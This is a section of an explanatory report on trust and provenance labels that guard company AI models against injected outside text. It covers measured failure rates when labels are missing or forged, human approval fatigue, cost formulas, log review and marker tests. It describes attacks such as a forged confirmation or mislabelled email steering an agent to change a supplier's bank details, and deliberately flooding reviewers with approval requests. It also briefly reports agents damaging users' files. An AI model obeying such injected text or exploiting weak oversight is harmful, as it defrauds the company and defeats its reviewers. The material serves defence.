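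Now suppose the company moves its wiki to new software, and the import lists one account as the author of every finance page. The labelling software can't find the old edit history, so it marks the pages untrusted. When an employee asks the assistant to set up a supplier using the onboarding page, the assistant reads the page and then has to ask for approval before each change.

The finance team complains within a day, so the company learns of the error quickly. The right fix is to restore the edit history and correct the label on the finance pages. A quicker fix would be to add the record-changing tool to FIDES's list of tools that may run even in an untrusted conversation. That would end the complaints, but it would also let the assistant change records after reading Marta's email or a random web page. This error would be much wider than the original, and nobody could see it.

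### Missing labels and corrupted labels

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when some labels disappear and others are false. Their system, PPMF, stores the source of each memory outside the text and compares it with the risk of the action the agent is about to take. They ran it on 726 scenarios built from AgentDojo runs. In 629 of these, outside text was meant to cause a risky action, and in the other 97 the user had confirmed the action. The table gives the results in percent.

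| What the researchers changed | Attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions that went through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Removed the source from 10% of records | 0 | 88.7 |
| Removed the source from 20% | 0 | 81.4 |
| Removed the user's confirmation from 20% | 0 | 78.4 |
| Relabelled 10% of outside sources as user history | 0 | 100 |
| Forged a confirmation on 10% | 8.8 | 100 |
| Relabelled 10% of risky actions as read-only | 11.2 | 100 |

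The pattern follows from PPMF's levels, which are, from lowest to highest, unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Reading requires at least "external", and opening a saved workflow requires "user history". Sending, deleting, paying and changing passwords all require "user-confirmed".

A record without a source is downgraded to "unknown", so a missing label can only block actions. The share of legitimate actions lost is close to the share of labels removed, because each missing label blocks roughly one legitimate action. In a separate test of 50 such blocks, each action went through after one user confirmation.

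A forged confirmation raises outside text to the trust level required for a payment. The read-only error has the same result by lowering the requirement until outside text meets it. In both tests, the attacks that got through roughly matched the labels corrupted, because no check after the gate would catch them.

Relabelling outside text as user history also makes it look more trustworthy than it is, but leaves it one level below "user-confirmed". That explains the zero, which shouldn't reassure anyone using a simpler scheme. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", outside text mislabelled as "trusted" passes the only check. Even in PPMF, the relabelled text could have directed the agent to open a saved workflow, which the test didn't count as an attack.

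The 9–11% isn't a forecast either, because Xu and colleagues corrupted a fixed share of the labels, whereas a company's labeling errors tend to cluster in one source. Someone who discovers the mislabeled feedback connector can use it for every attempt, and the correct labels on the other 90% of the company's content won't help.

Tools need correct labels too, as the read-only test shows. Yan had a model label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools the model hadn't seen, its main label matched the human one for 90, and its full set of action labels matched for 69. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, and some of the mismatches would only cause extra prompts. Still, a company that lets a model decide which tools are consequential should check the labels by hand, which takes an afternoon for an assistant with 20 tools.

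### How many approvals correct labels already need

Even when every label is right, someone has to approve the actions that fail a policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests for approval on AgentDojo, over all the tasks each agent completed. The table shows their results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approval requests | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
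| Plain label tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The gap between FIDES and Prudentia was larger with o4-mini, at 36.8 requests versus 19.2, although FIDES also completed slightly more tasks (75.7% versus 73.2%).

When a source is wrongly marked untrusted, the user has to answer some of the approval requests that correct labels would avoid. Tests with *Flowsh*, the labelled command-line shell, give an idea of how much work depends on these approvals. When the user denied every request, the share of knowledge tasks completed fell from 88.2% to 58.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it fell from 67.8% to 61.8%.

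Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would review each request properly. That is the weakest assumption in the whole arrangement.

### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work to do with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

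Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious. A payment to the account ending 4471 looks like any other payment, so the finance team might well do worse.

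In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about the work rather than its safety, but people do seem to read a plan more closely than one more command after dozens of others that day. This supports asking once for approval of a whole task, as long as the request includes every step.

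People don't necessarily review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed every action. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the seven excessive actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why this group was more lenient.

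Part of the problem is that some prompts leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. The prompt "Update supplier record?" has the same fault. The company assistant should display the old account number, the new one, and the email containing the new number. Kolluri and colleagues also want approval screens to show the label and origin of the data.

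Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more willing to approve an action that matched what they had asked the agent to do. This habit is sensible, but it offers no protection when an employee asks for an invoice to be paid and only the account number is wrong.

Attackers can also make the fatigue worse on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause it. Someone could send the company thirty dull emails that each trigger an approval request, then put the real attack in the next one. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems also erodes the skills that oversight needs, but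 they don't measure the effect.

Many users switch permission requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's permissions and that no product they surveyed had a principled way to narrow them again. A company can partly address this by giving every exception an expiry date.

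### A break-even calculation

An untrusted label is worth its cost when

r × L > n × c

where r is the monthly risk that the label averts, L is the loss, n is the number of extra approvals a month and c is the cost of each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that labelling a source untrusted adds 200 approvals a month at $1 each, roughly a minute of an employee's time, and that a successful attack would cost $500,000. The label pays for itself once it averts a monthly risk above

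200 × $1 / $500,000 = 0.04%

That is one averted loss in about 208 years. Nobody can estimate such a small risk for a single mailbox, but it would be hard to argue that any source strangers can write to has a lower risk than this.

The 0.04% threshold counts only attacks that the label averts, and employees tired of approval requests may miss some. If they catch only 13.6% of bad requests, as in Anthropic's test, the monthly probability of an attack reaching the approval screen has to be at least 0.04% / 0.136 ≈ 0.3% for the label to be worth its cost. If they catch 5%, it has to be at least 0.8%. The company could instead block the action outright. Doing the job by hand might cost $5 rather than $1, but blocking doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so the threshold would be 0.2%.

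The answer changes a lot with what the assistant can do. All the figures in the table are invented, and each approval still costs $1.

| What the assistant can do | Extra approvals a month | Worst loss | Break-even monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send data outside and change records | 200 | $500,000 | 0.04% |
| Change ticket priorities, send nothing outside | 50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| Change supplier bank details, send nothing outside | 50 | $500,000 | 0.01% |

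In the second row, an attacker can't steal anything, so the worst outcome is that somebody has to clean up the ticket system. The case for the label is 25 times weaker, and the company might reasonably drop the approvals and keep a log. The case is stronger in the third row, because a payment to the wrong account can cost as much as a leak and there are fewer approvals to pay for.

The 200 extra approvals also make employees less careful with all the others, including the most important ones, and the formula leaves this out.

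### Dry runs

Before enforcing anything, a deployer can have the software compute labels and log what it would have blocked. FIDES has a setting for this, and Microsoft suggests adding it to an existing agent, watching the log, and turning on enforcement once the false alarm rate is acceptable. Amazon's AWS offers a log-only mode for a single policy or a whole set, so a company can test one new rule while the old ones stay in force.

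The dry run should last long enough to include jobs that run only once a month, such as the payment run. The new rules provide no protection during the dry run, so any existing approval steps should stay in place.

A log of would-be blocks also reveals only one kind of error, labels that are too strict. It can show that the finance pages have the wrong label, but the feedback connector will never appear in it. If a company turns on enforcement because the log is quiet, its labels may be correct, or they may be far too generous.

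### What GitHub's filtering logs contain

GitHub publishes the filter logs for the repository where it develops Agentic Workflows. For each item it removes, the filter records the tool that fetched it, the author, the author's relationship to the repository, and the reason for removal. GitHub Next recommends starting at the "approved" level, reviewing what the filter removed, and then adjusting.

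GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026), dated 19 March, counted 1,543 removals over 52 workflow runs in a week. (DIFC, decentralized information-flow control, is the formal model behind the filter.) Two workflows that sort and moderate the public's issues accounted for 80% of the removals. The report attributes the week's total to heavy issue activity on 19 March, when 95% of the removals happened. But GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) dates the release that introduced the minimum levels to the same day, so the surge may largely be due to the new filter starting up.

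Few of these removals seem to result from wrong labels. Strangers had written the issues, and the filter labelled them accordingly. But the minimum trust level was too high in workflows that were meant to read strangers' issues. Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" would have admitted only 210 of the 1,543 items, because the rest were at the lowest level, "none".

The number of removals is also a poor measure of how many problems there are. On 1 April GitHub reported 439 removals in 13 runs, and the same two issues appeared in nearly every run of some workflows, which kept trying to read them and failing. A maintainer's decision about those two issues could have prevented many of the repeated removals.

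Spikes like these create pressure to relax the rules. After 940 removals on 6 April, compared with about 67 on a normal day, a GitHub issue listed relaxing the filter for the workflow responsible as an option. Relaxing the filter can be right for a workflow that only reads and reports, but a spike in removals would be a bad reason to mark the content itself as approved.

An automated workflow writes these reports, and its advice needs checking. The March report suggested a kind of permission that GitHub's reference page doesn't list. The April report described "unapproved" items as reviewed and rejected, but that level covers anything written by a contributor. It also suggested automatically approving issues that meet quality criteria, which a careful attacker could satisfy.

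A log that shows no removals is just as hard to interpret. GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) listed 33 removals for the week to 18 May. Three days later, GitHub reported none for the past seven days and took this to mean that all the content had met the required level. That may be true, but the count would also be zero if the filter had wrongly approved everything. Missing data can't be ruled out in general either, because on 12 May a limit on requests to GitHub's own servers had prevented it from fetching the details.

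### Sampling what the policy blocked and what it allowed

Someone should regularly go through a sample of blocked actions and decide what caused each block:

- If the label is wrong, correct it at the source.
- If the label is right but the rule is too strict for the task, change the rule for that task only.
- If the record of the source or of the user's confirmation is missing, repair the software that lost it.
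- If everything is right, leave it alone.

The third case can look like the first. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the labels were correct throughout, but PPMF blocked about 21% of the confirmed actions because the user's confirmation wasn't among the ten memories the search returned. When the search returned 20 memories, it blocked 1%.

Reviewers need to sample allowed actions too, but companies are likely to skip this step because nobody complains about an action that worked. The reviewer picks consequential actions that went through, follows the parents in the provenance record back to the original text, and asks who could have written that text. This requires a log of allowed actions with their labels, which neither FIDES's audit log nor GitHub's removal log provides.

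A random sample is good at estimating the overall error rate and bad at finding one broken connector. If a reviewer checks 300 actions and finds no wrong label, the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the feedback connector supplied the text behind 0.5% of the actions, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

It is better to take ten actions from every source and connector, however little traffic each has.

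### Marker tests

The most direct way to find content wrongly marked as trusted is to write some as an outsider and see which label it gets.

1. List every route by which an outsider's text could arrive, such as an email, the ticket form, the feedback form, a shared document, a calendar invitation and a public issue.
2. From an account outside the company, send one harmless made-up fact by each route, with a different invented name in each. "The Tamsin kettle also comes in green" is enough. The text should contain no instruction.
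3. Wait until the index and any nightly jobs have run.
4. Search the index, the wiki, the tickets and the assistant's saved notes for each name, and write down the label on every copy.
5. Ask the assistant to summarise one of the items and save a note, then look up the note's label.

Every copy should be labeled untrusted. In the example company, the name from the feedback form would appear on a product page with a trusted label. Because the tester sent a different name through each route, they would know which route it had taken. The name sent through the ticket form might appear in the wiki's list of known problems.

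An invented product name works better as a marker than a random string of characters, which a summary would probably leave out. The same test can catch trusted pages that are wrongly labeled untrusted. For example, a finance employee can add a marker to a finance page and check whether the label comes back untrusted.

Markers reveal only the routes on the tester's list, so it helps to have someone from each team add to it. Markers also can't reveal a stolen account, because text from that account gets the owner's label, as it should.

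### When to check again

Labels mostly go wrong when something around them changes. A new connector, or a new option in an existing one, needs a marker test before the assistant reads from it. If an administrator adds guests to a group or makes a link editable by anyone, the software should recalculate the writer sets of everything the group or link gives access to. A change in the registration of an allowlisted domain should also trigger a review.

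Suppliers can also rewrite a tool's description at any time, and Yan warns that a model may label the same description differently on different runs. The company should therefore store the label that a person checked and review it when the description changes, instead of having a model label the tool again each time.

Waiting for a yearly audit would leave most of these errors in place for months. The directory, the wiki and the connector software usually log such changes already, so a short script can open a review task for each one.

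### Repairing a wrong label

If a label is too generous, the company should lower it before investigating, because investigating first gives an attacker more time. Lowering it requires some extra approvals for a few days. On GitHub, a team can do this for a single issue by adding a refusal label, or for an account across all of an organisation's workflows by adding the account to a shared list of blocked users.

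Raising a label needs more care. The reviewer should find out why the label was too low and correct only that source. The finance pages need their edit history restored, and nothing else in the wiki has to change.

After discovering the feedback connector, the company has to change the source's label. It also has to use its provenance records to find the summaries, saved notes and wiki pages that drew on customers' text, and recalculate their labels, including those of notes based on other notes.

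If the text was malicious, lowering its label isn't enough, because the assistant can still repeat a false statement from it. The company has to withdraw the source and use the same records to remove what came from it. In Motwani's study, this removed every planted item.

The difficulty is that removing planted notes can also remove genuine ones. According to Motwani, another study, *MemSecBench*, found that this loss is the main obstacle to repair. The software can often avoid it by rebuilding a note instead of deleting it. If a summary drew on Marta's email and a finance page, and the email turns out to be fraudulent, the assistant can rewrite the summary from the finance page alone.

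Values that an employee has approved are the hardest to trace if they then count as the user's own, as in Motwani's design. If an employee approved the account ending 4471 because of the fraudulent email, the record should still list that email as a parent, so that withdrawing the email also flags the approval for review. Any endorsement of the email itself also has to be cancelled.

Correcting a label doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. Someone has to go through the log of allowed actions for everything that depended on the withdrawn source, then reverse the record changes, call the bank about any payments, and tell the people who received false information. The markers from the last test are convenient for rehearsing a withdrawal. After withdrawing them as if they were malicious, someone can search for the invented names again. Any copy that remains shows where the provenance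 record has a gap.
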